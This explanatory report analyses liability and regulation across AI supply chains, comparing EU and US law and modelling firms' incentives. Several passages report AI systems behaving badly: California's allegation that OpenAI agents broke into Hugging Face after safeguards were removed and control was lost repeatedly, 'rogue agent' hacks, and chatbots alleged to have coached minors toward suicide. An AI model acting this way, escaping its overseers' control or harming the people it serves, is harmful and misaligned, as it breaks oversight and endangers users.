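Even when the data are accurate, a company can also reduce the charge it pays without reducing its emissions. Suppose a foreign company has a clean mill that emits 1 tonne of CO2 per tonne of steel and a dirty one that emits 2.5. Each makes a million tonnes of steel a year, and the company has been selling the dirty mill's steel to Europe. Once the charge applies, the company sends Europe the clean mill's steel and sells the dirty mill's steel elsewhere. The emissions embedded in Europe's imports fall from 2.5 million tonnes to 1 million, but the two mills still emit 3.5 million tonnes in total.

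Resources for the Future calls this "reshuffling". The EU could prevent some of it by charging every mill in a country, or every mill a company owns, the average rate. But a clean mill would then pay for other mills' emissions and have less reason to stay clean. The rule may also be hard to defend legally.

Reshuffling also makes it hard to predict how well the border charge will work. Coster and colleagues simulated a carbon price of €100 a tonne and found it cut the emissions embedded in French manufacturers' materials by only 0.42%. Adding a border charge increased the cut to 3.07% and more than reversed the leakage, though it also raised prices. But their model uses average emissions for each industry in each country, so it leaves out an exporter's choice between a clean mill and a dirty one. It also covers only France and can't show what happens to global emissions.

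Exporters can also avoid the charge by processing the steel further before they ship it. A charge on sheet steel that doesn't apply to car doors encourages foreign companies to export car doors instead. The EU's latest reform is mainly an attempt to fix this.

### The December 2026 reform

On 1 December 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism to 417 more products made largely of steel or aluminium, starting in January 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists three conditions for including a product: carbon costs must make up at least 5% of its total cost, imports must account for at least 10% of the EU market, and its production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions. The annual value of the imports covered would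 rise from €111 billion to €265 billion.

These conditions are a sensible way to choose which products to cover, because a manufacturer gains little by moving abroad to avoid a very small cost. The choice was also political. *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026) reports that the Commission had proposed about 180 products and Parliament 457. Parliament also failed to remove a clause that allows temporary exemptions. These would apply in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). A company deciding whether to build a cleaner mill may worry that the EU will suspend the charge when steel becomes expensive.

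Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the deal formally. Norway and Iceland will join the scheme on 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026).

### Objections from exporting countries

Exporting countries have objected to the EU's border charge since before it became law. In April 2021, ministers from Brazil, South Africa, India and China issued a joint statement calling unilateral border charges discriminatory. Russia began a dispute over the EU's charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025.

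Critics of carbon border charges mainly argue that they are unfair. Under the climate treaties, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", so poorer countries that have emitted less in the past can set easier targets. Pirlot argues that border charges are hard to reconcile with this principle, because an Indian steelmaker selling to Europe faces Europe's carbon price whatever target India has chosen. She sees Europe's scheme as an attempt to steer the world towards uniform rules.

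The models partly support this objection. Branger and Quirion found that border charges shift part of the cost of climate policy onto countries outside the scheme. Global economic welfare fell in the studies that reported it, although none of them counted the benefit of lower emissions.

The EU can answer the charge of protectionism by pointing out that it deducts any carbon price a producer has paid at home, so a government that introduces one can keep the money. This is a reasonable answer, but it does little for a poor country that can't easily run a carbon market or verify its factories' emissions.

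### What carries over to AI rules

Neither a developer's threat to leave Europe nor the fact that few have left is strong evidence about whether AI rules cause leakage. Researchers needed many years of data to find leakage under the EU's carbon market, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models are only a few months old. The climate evidence suggests watching investment first. Researchers could start recording now where developers open new laboratories and which models they withhold from Europe, as a baseline for later comparison.

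They would also need a unit to count. If a rule led to 20 fewer untested models at home and caused 3 more abroad, the leakage rate would be 15%. But untested models, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, differ in how harmful they are.

The EU already applies its AI rules to models supplied from abroad, so it doesn't need a border charge to reach them. It still has to find out what went into a foreign model. Training compute is the closest equivalent to embedded emissions, though it is a poor guide to danger and omits the teacher model's share when a model is distilled. If a developer such as Base, the hypothetical foreign firm, refused to report its compute, the Commission could assume a high default value and leave the developer to prove that the true figure was lower. At present, Base's refusal can instead lower the compute limit for a fine-tuner such as Tuner, which didn't choose to keep the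 figure secret.

Developers could reshuffle too, by selling a carefully tested model in Europe and a cheaper, untested one elsewhere. The testing would still give Europeans some protection, because much of the harm from a bad model, such as a wrong diagnosis, happens where people use it. It would not protect them from a cyberattack that someone in another country launched with the untested model.

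## Who is liable when a model in the chain causes harm?

If a wrong diagnosis injures a patient, a fine on the developer does not pay for the patient's care. Compensation depends on liability law, which differs between the EU and the United States.

### Fault, defect and cause

Courts can hold a firm liable on two main grounds. The first is fault, usually negligence, such as a fine-tuner's failure to check whether its model still refuses dangerous requests. The second is strict product liability, which requires the injured person to show that the product was defective, roughly meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under strict liability, a developer may have to pay even if it tested the product conscientiously.

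Both grounds require causation, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness or the defect. For a fine-tuned model, Hacker and Holweg would test this using their comparison of the original and modified versions. If the original doesn't produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the fine-tuner would be liable. If it does, the base developer would be liable, and if both firms contributed, both could be.

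Suppose Base's model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug in 2% of tests, and Tuner's version does so in 6%. If fine-tuning added new errors and left the old ones in place, the share of dangerous answers that Tuner caused is

(6 − 2) / 6 ≈ 67%

A court that asks only which firm more likely than not caused the harm would hold Tuner liable but not Base, even though Base's model was already unsafe. Hacker and Holweg would let the victim pursue both firms when the fine-tuner has made an existing risk worse. That seems fairer, since Base would otherwise benefit from Tuner's bad work.

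Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models to keep the originals available for such tests. If a base developer had not deposited its model, courts would presume that the fault was in that model until the developer showed otherwise. They accept that this presumption would need new legislation.

### When one firm can't pay

Under joint and several liability, the victim may recover the whole loss from any one liable firm, which can then seek the other firms' shares from them. Under several liability, each firm owes the victim only its own share. Suppose a court assigns 20% of the responsibility for the €10 million loss to App, 50% to Tuner, which is bankrupt, and 30% to Base.

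| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| The victim can collect from App | €10 million | €2 million |
| App can recover from Base | €3 million | Nothing |
| App's final cost | €7 million | €2 million |
| The victim's uncompensated loss | Nothing | €5 million |

Joint liability is hard on App, which pays €7 million even though its share is 20%. But App chose Tuner as a supplier and could have asked whether it was insured, while the customer had no chance to ask. Some courts would instead divide Tuner's missing €5 million between App and Base.

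### What the EU's new directive covers

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Its revised law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that firms put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", left out products marketed on that day, and a correction in May 2026 changed it to "after 8 December".

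Older products stay under the old directive, which left it unclear whether software is a product. A chatbot that went on sale in November 2026 remains under the old rules, at least until its maker modifies it substantially. It will probably be years before higher courts rule on the new directive in an AI case.

The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly covers software. Its recitals add that it makes no difference whether people install the software or use it through the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The recitals don't mention providers of models, but a model inside an application is very likely a "component", a term that includes any intangible item built into a product or connected with it, as well as digital services that the product needs in order to work. Base therefore couldn't avoid the directive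 by keeping its model on foreign servers and selling access through an API.

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so it leaves out much of what goes wrong with AI in offices.

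### Open-source models

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face is probably exempt.

The case is harder when a company gives away weights to attract customers for its other services, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. The licence may matter too. The recitals describe open-source licences as allowing anyone to run, copy, change and share the software, but Google's licence for Gemma bans certain uses.

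If App builds an exempt model into a product it sells, App, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects. The injured person can still sue App, but App has no claim under the directive against whoever made the mistake.

### Whom an injured person can sue in the EU

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component that it chose to include |
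| Component maker | Its component is defective and made the whole product defective |
| Firm that substantially modifies a product | It worked outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied the modified product |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Company that stores, packs or ships the product | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and no importer or representative is inside it |
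| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | It fails to name its own supplier or a liable firm in the EU within a month of being asked |

A firm that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as the manufacturer. An integrator that adds only a few instructions and its brand to another firm's model is therefore fully liable for the product it sells.

The entry on representatives could matter a great deal for foreign developers that have appointed one under the AI Act. The liability directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to carry out specified tasks. That person is liable alongside the manufacturer, so on a plain reading, Base's representative could owe an injured person the full €10 million. Anyone considering the role should want insurance, or a promise from Base to cover the cost.

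A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the cause was software within its control, including a missing safety update. A developer that runs its model behind an API clearly has that control. The position is less certain for developers that release weights, because "control" also includes consenting to another firm's modification. If Base's licence expressly allows fine-tuning, that might count as consent to everything Tuner does. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection with another product merely by failing to prohibit it, but an express licence goes further. A court might reasonably require consent to the particular modification, since Base can't supervise thousands of strangers.

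If Tuner is liable as a modifier, it can defend itself by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product it didn't affect. Fine-tuning may alter the whole model, so Tuner's best evidence would be that Base's original model gives the same harmful answer.

### Proving a defect inside a model

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Few people could do this for a neural network, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

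A court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. The defendant may even have to compile what it knows into new documents. The court must keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets. The duty to disclose applies only to the firms in the lawsuit, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. An injured person who sues only App may therefore learn little about how Base trained the model.

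The court must also presume that the product was defective if any one of these conditions holds:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Compute thresholds can affect private lawsuits because of the condition about safety rules. If Tuner stays below the EU's one-third limit, it has no provider duties under the AI Act to break, so the claimant can't use a breach of those duties to establish a presumption against Tuner.

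Another presumption applies when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such technology, and under them claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works. The claimant still has to show that a defect is likely, and the defendant can rebut every presumption, so Hacker and Holweg overstate the change when they call it a "far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof".

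Defendants can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may abolish this defence for some products. The defence wouldn't help a fine-tuner whose training weakened a model's safeguards, because that risk is well known.

Firms that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can reduce what they owe the injured person. But a small software company can get its customer to agree not to seek reimbursement from it. If Tuner is small enough and has such an agreement with App, App bears Tuner's share as well as its own.

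### The AI Liability Directive

Each country's own law covers losses outside the directive, and it usually requires fault. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions its software generated, because it had to act once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same reasoning to chatbots, covering fine-tuners and deployers as well as base developers. But the claimant normally has to prove fault without the new directive's presumptions.

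The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. She wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right,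 replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which don't yet apply, and accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation".

The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says the centre-right MEP Axel Voss is among those who see gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents.

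The AI Act is a poor answer to the complaint about compensation, because it regulates firms without giving injured people a right to damages. The centre-right could better cite the revised product directive, which already makes AI companies pay for physical injuries, much as the maker of the charger would have to. But that directive would not have helped Hugging Face after the July 2026 break-in, because Hugging Face is a company and the models were still in testing. Van Sparrentak's proposal is meant to cover such cases.

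### Component makers in American law

The United States has no federal product liability statute. State courts developed most of the law, including a rule for suppliers of parts known as the component-parts doctrine. A supplier is liable for harm from a finished product in either of two situations:

1. The component itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

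Otherwise, the maker of a sound component isn't liable for what other firms build with it. A company that sells valves can't be expected to study every machine that contains one. Base would make the same argument about a general-purpose model. The argument is reasonable when an integrator gives the model bad instructions, but weak when the model itself gives dangerous answers to ordinary questions.

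### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known test of this doctrine in AI began with the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

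In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google. A court must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it decided only that Garcia's allegations, if proven, would be enough to make Google liable.

The judge held that Garcia's allegations about Google were enough for both versions of the component-parts rule. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Showing only that the app used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly wouldn't have been enough. The judge compared that to a generic drug maker copying another company's label, which doesn't make the other company a supplier.

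The judge's reasoning on integration is questionable. She treated this case as different from an earlier one in which a supplier had designed car seats together with the car maker, and the court found no substantial participation. Renting out chips seems, if anything, a smaller contribution to a product's design than helping to design its seats. The ruling makes more sense as a response to everything Garcia alleged about the two companies' relationship, and it is weak support for suing a cloud company that only rents out machines.

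The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its model and to services that Google had tailored to the app. In a 2023 case against Twitter, the Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim because the platforms offered everyone the same service. A base developer that sells a standard API is therefore less exposed to such claims than one that sends its engineers to help a customer build a risky product.

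The app's maker had argued that software isn't a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge didn't dismiss the case on that ground and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the ruling and had not created any component of the app, and Garcia's lawyer called the decision against Google historic.

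In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court has decided whether Google supplied a defective component. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

### Other rulings on AI suppliers and users

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes two other decisions. In one, from July 2024, a federal court in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants. The court accepted that a supplier could be liable as the employers' agent, but it didn't find that Workday had discriminated. If this theory succeeds, a supplier that takes over a decision from its customer could also take on some of the customer's liability.

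The other decision was final, though it came from a small-claims tribunal in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a fare, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. It didn't have to consider the liability of whoever supplied the chatbot.

Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. That rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which person is responsible when one firm trains the agent, another configures it and a third tells it what to do.

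In another lawsuit, which reached federal court in November 2026, a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning her suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. If the allegations are true, the component-parts doctrine would matter less than in Garcia's case, because Google supplied both the model and the product.

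### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face concerns a base developer's conduct before it had sold anything. The state filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

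The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had allegedly removed safeguards from the models for its experiments while assuring the public that it kept the models under strict control. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has reported that its models carried out the break-in, but no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

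California relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that interferes with rights the whole public shares. Public nuisance could be a powerful tool against several firms at once. In an earlier lead paint case, California courts held three manufacturers jointly and severally liable for the cost of making homes safe. The doctrine has also failed, as when Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected its use against an opioid maker in 2021.

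*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), in which the California Attorney General's Office announced the lawsuit, argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But the state is seeking penalties and changes to OpenAI's conduct, not damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators from both parties called in September 2026 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The idea remains a proposal, and the criminal part would be difficult to apply along a supply chain, because serious crimes usually require proof of what a defendant knew or intended. Several firms could contribute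 to an agent's attack without any of their employees intending it.

An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, deals more directly with the chain. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue the developers. A deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as a developer. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make a company like Base easier to sue.

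### The €10 million loss in both systems

Suppose App's customer is a company that lost €10 million by relying on the product for a business decision. The EU directive gives the company no claim against any of the three firms. It can sue App for breach of contract, but App's terms may cap damages at a small amount. It has no contract with Tuner or Base, and the general negligence rule in Germany, for example, doesn't cover purely financial losses.

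Hacker and Holweg see a possible way round this. German law also allows claims against a firm that breaks a statute meant to protect individuals, and they think the AI Act clearly qualifies. That may be true of its rules on high-risk systems, but it is less convincing for duties such as keeping technical documents about a model. Tuner also has no provider duties to break. American courts generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses too, so in both Germany and the United States this customer's only good claim is probably under its contract with App.

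Suppose instead the customer is a private individual. App's product recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, and the resulting brain damage will cost €10 million in care and lost earnings. All three firms marketed their work after the new directive took effect.

| Defendant | What the victim must prove in the EU | What the victim must prove in the US | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | The product was defective and caused the injury | The same, or that App was careless | App may be unable to pay |
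| Tuner | Its version was defective and made App's product defective | The same, or that it took a substantial part in a harmful integration | Tuner may show that App's instructions caused the error |
| Base | Its original model was defective and contributed to the injury | The same, and that the court has power over Base | The original model may give the correct dose |

In Europe, App is the easiest firm to sue. The victim doesn't have to find out which firm introduced the error, because App is liable for its components as well as its own work. A medical product that recommends a dangerous dose in answer to an ordinary question may count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would presume a defect. The victim should still sue Tuner and Base to get access to their evidence, and because App is unlikely to have €10 million.

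Whether a claim against Base succeeds depends heavily on the test results for the original model. If Base's version also gave the dangerous answer, Base is probably liable for the whole amount, and the victim may be able to collect it from Base's representative in the EU. If the error appeared only after Tuner's training, Base should not be liable unless a court decides that its licence amounted to consent. Tuner would be liable, but it is in another country, and a European judgment is of little use there unless local courts enforce it.

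An American victim has an advantage in gathering evidence, because courts can order firms outside the lawsuit to produce documents. Suing a foreign developer is harder. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that a worker injured by a machine in New Jersey couldn't sue its British manufacturer there, although the machine had reached the state through an American distributor. Base, which sold its model to Tuner in another country and never dealt with App, would also argue that the court had no jurisdiction over it.

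The amount an American victim recovers also depends on the state. In California, when several firms supply a single defective product, each is generally liable for the whole loss. In Florida, each normally pays only its own share of the loss, so if Tuner were bankrupt and responsible for half, the victim would go without €5 million. An EU victim would lose out too if App and Tuner were both bankrupt and Base was not liable. The directive allows member states to set up compensation funds for such victims, but doesn't require them to.

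## How do liability rules change what each firm does?

A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability thus addresses the core problem of advanced AI, that developers create risks that fall mostly on other people. In a supply chain, however, the firm held liable may not be the one that could have prevented the harm, or may not have enough money to pay for it.

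### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose App's medical product has a 4% chance each year of causing a €10 million loss, an expected loss of €400,000 a year. App could prevent the loss by paying doctors €300,000 a year to check the answers, while Tuner could prevent it by adding €20,000 worth of training examples. Tuner will spend the €20,000 if it is liable. If App is liable instead, it may spend the €300,000, unless it realises that Tuner could fix the problem and pays it to do so.

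Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that policy works better when policymakers can identify both the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. An AI supply chain may have no single such actor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law to argue that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the law does not hold liable will do too little to prevent it. In one of its examples, a person who approves an AI agent's last step can be held liable, but the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not liable.

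Dividing the loss among all the firms can still leave each with too little reason to test. Suppose Base, Tuner and App could each spend €60,000 on tests, and each firm's tests would cut the expected loss by €100,000. All three should test. But if each firm pays a third of any loss, its own tests save it only about €33,000, so none of them tests. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström showed that teams in general have this problem when nobody can observe individual effort, because dividing exactly the team's total output among its members doesn't give all of them enough reason to work.

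A negligence rule can give each firm a stronger reason to test. If two of the three firms have tested and the third hasn't, a court can make the third pay the whole loss. But the court then has to find out who tested what, and firms rarely see each other's work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes too far in also claiming that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among these parties. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes, although only for claims under the state's antidiscrimination law.

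### Firms that can't pay

Another difficulty is the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell analysed in 1986. A firm can't pay more than it has, so it ignores the part of a possible loss that exceeds its assets. If App has €0.5 million and causes a €10 million loss, it pays at most 5% of that loss.

Suppose a yearly safety review costs €50,000 and lowers the chance of the loss from 4% to 1%. It reduces the expected loss by

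(4% − 1%) × €10 million = €300,000

so it is well worth the money. But App saves only

(4% − 1%) × €0.5 million = €15,000

and has no financial reason to pay for the review. Under a negligence rule App would owe nothing if it had done the review, so its saving would be slightly larger, 4% of €0.5 million or €20,000. That still isn't enough. App also gains nothing from a precaution that limits the damage to €1 million, because it would go bankrupt either way.

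A large firm that did the same work would pay for the review.

| Yearly cost | A large firm does the work | App does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review | €50,000 | Nothing |
| Expected payments to victims | €100,000 | €20,000 |
| Firm's total | €150,000 | €20,000 |
| Expected loss left with victims | Nothing | €380,000 |

App can therefore undercut the large firm by up to €130,000 a year, although its way of working costs society €250,000 more. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a customer that picks the cheapest supplier will tend to pick the one with the least to lose. A large developer can get the same advantage by leaving risky applications to small partners or a thinly funded subsidiary.

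Other industries seem to have responded to this incentive. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. There is no comparable estimate for AI, where small firms may also form simply because building on another firm's model is cheap.

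### Insurance and minimum capital

The law could require App to carry €10 million of insurance. A fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, would be €400,000 without the safety review and €100,000 with it. App would then spend €50,000 on the review to save €300,000 in premiums. This works only if the insurer can tell whether App has done the review. If every firm pays the same premium, insurance could make App less careful than before, because App no longer risks even its own €0.5 million. The US government made a similar mistake when it charged nuclear operators for indemnity according to reactor size, which gave them no extra reason to run their reactors safely.

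Insurers are moving away from covering AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders haven't checked. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites data showing 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the US. No "admitted" product (one from an insurer with an ordinary state licence) replaces the missing cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) also finds insurers preparing to exclude AI.

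Making insurance compulsory now could therefore shut many small firms out of the market, including careful ones. It might also create the demand that insurers need before they develop such policies. One start-up, Harbor, wants to address the monitoring problem directly by monitoring every AI agent a client runs, blocking bad actions and covering the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). But Harbor has raised only $10 million, roughly the size of the loss in App's case, so it would need backing from larger insurers.

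A minimum capital rule needs no insurer. If App had to hold €10 million, it would bear the whole loss and have the right incentive. But if it paid 8% for the extra €9.5 million and earned 3% on it, the rule would cost €475,000 a year, more than the harm it was meant to prevent. A smaller requirement could be enough to make the safety review worthwhile for App. It would need about €1.7 million at stake, because 3% of that is about €50,000. However, victims would still go largely unpaid after an accident.

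*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk AI agents might have to insure themselves or post a bond before being certified. Limiting the requirement to high-risk products seems right, because a recipe assistant is very unlikely to cause a €10 million loss.

### Liability for the firm upstream

A third remedy is to make Base liable for whatever App can't pay. Joint and several liability does this when both firms are liable for the same harm. Base would then have reason to test its model in medical settings, ask App for proof of insurance, and refuse customers who seem careless.

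Base might charge more instead. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models a provider and the firms that build on its model, finds that a liable provider may easily pass the cost on through higher access fees. Higher fees still have some benefit, because they discourage risky products that don't earn enough to cover their harm. But if the fee is the same for everyone, a careful integrator helps pay for the harm a careless one causes. To reward care, Base has to know something about how its customers work and charge them accordingly.

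Holding downstream users liable can also change what an upstream firm builds. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a company chooses between a medical model whose accuracy differs between two groups of patients and one that is equally accurate for both. Raising doctors' liability improves patients' health up to a point, and then makes the company switch to the equally accurate design. Patients as a whole may be better or worse off after the switch, depending on the values assumed in the analysis. In the cases examined, the best level of liability was right at the switching point, which would be very hard for a legislator to find. The comparison counts only patients' health, not costs to doctors or the company.

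The worst AI accidents may cause more damage than any private firm could pay for. The economists Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can deal efficiently with AI's ordinary risks, but not when firms also do research to reduce extreme risks. In that case, regulation that limits the extreme risks can work better than liability. This weakens Weil's argument for making liability central to AI policy, at least where a single accident could cost more than the developer is worth.

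### How contracts move the bill

Firms in a chain also decide by contract who will pay. Terms of use can ban medical advice, for example, so that an integrator who offers it breaches the contract. A disclaimer rejects promises about quality, a cap limits what one firm can claim from another, and an indemnity requires one firm to cover claims against the other. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that software companies have long used such contracts to offer their products "as-is" and disclaim liability.

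Some AI developers use contracts to limit their liability and divide it with customers. In their 2025 terms for business customers, OpenAI and Anthropic generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both agreed to defend customers against claims that the developer's models or training data infringed intellectual property. In return, OpenAI's customers agreed to cover it against claims arising from the applications they built. For many individual users, OpenAI capped its liability at the past year's payments or $100, whichever was more.

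If App pays Base €30,000 a year under terms like these, it can recover at most €30,000 of a €10 million loss, or 0.3%. App may accept this because the price is low, but a small firm buying a standard API has little chance to negotiate. Developers will indemnify customers against copyright claims, a risk they control through their training data, but not against injuries caused by a product they have never seen.

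Contracts can improve safety when they move the cost of harm to the firm that can prevent it, but they can also move that cost to a firm that can't pay. App's promise to cover Base's losses is worth no more than App's €0.5 million, so a well-advised Base would insist on insurance too. These contracts between firms don't limit what an injured patient can claim.

This arrangement fails when a developer releases its model's weights. Meta's licences for its Llama models require anyone who uses or distributes the models to indemnify Meta against third-party claims, but that clause is of little use if Meta doesn't know who the user is. A fine-tuner may also pass the model on under a different licence, as often happens on Hugging Face, and the next firm may never have agreed to Meta's terms. A developer that gives its weights away also has no access fee to raise and no account to suspend. Making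 the developer liable for all later harm would therefore mainly affect whether it releases the model, and would have little effect on how people use it afterwards.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule aimed at one firm also changes what the others do. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a general developer and a specialist, such as Base and App. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The general developer then chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist builds on the result. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance.

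Their 2025 preprint, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, includes a version with safety alone. If the general developer brings the product to safety level b and the specialist raises it to s, their profits in the simplest case are

general developer: share × s − b²

specialist: (1 − share) × s − (s − b)²

The squared terms are the costs, so each extra step towards safety costs more than the last. If revenue is split equally and no liability rule applies, the specialist always adds 0.25 to the product's safety. The general developer also invests 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5.

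Suppose a rule requires only the specialist to ensure that the product reaches a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than its level without the rule. The general developer can then invest nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist complies because it just about breaks even, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. The table applies the same formulas to other rules.

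| Minimum safety level | General developer invests | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| General developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| General developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

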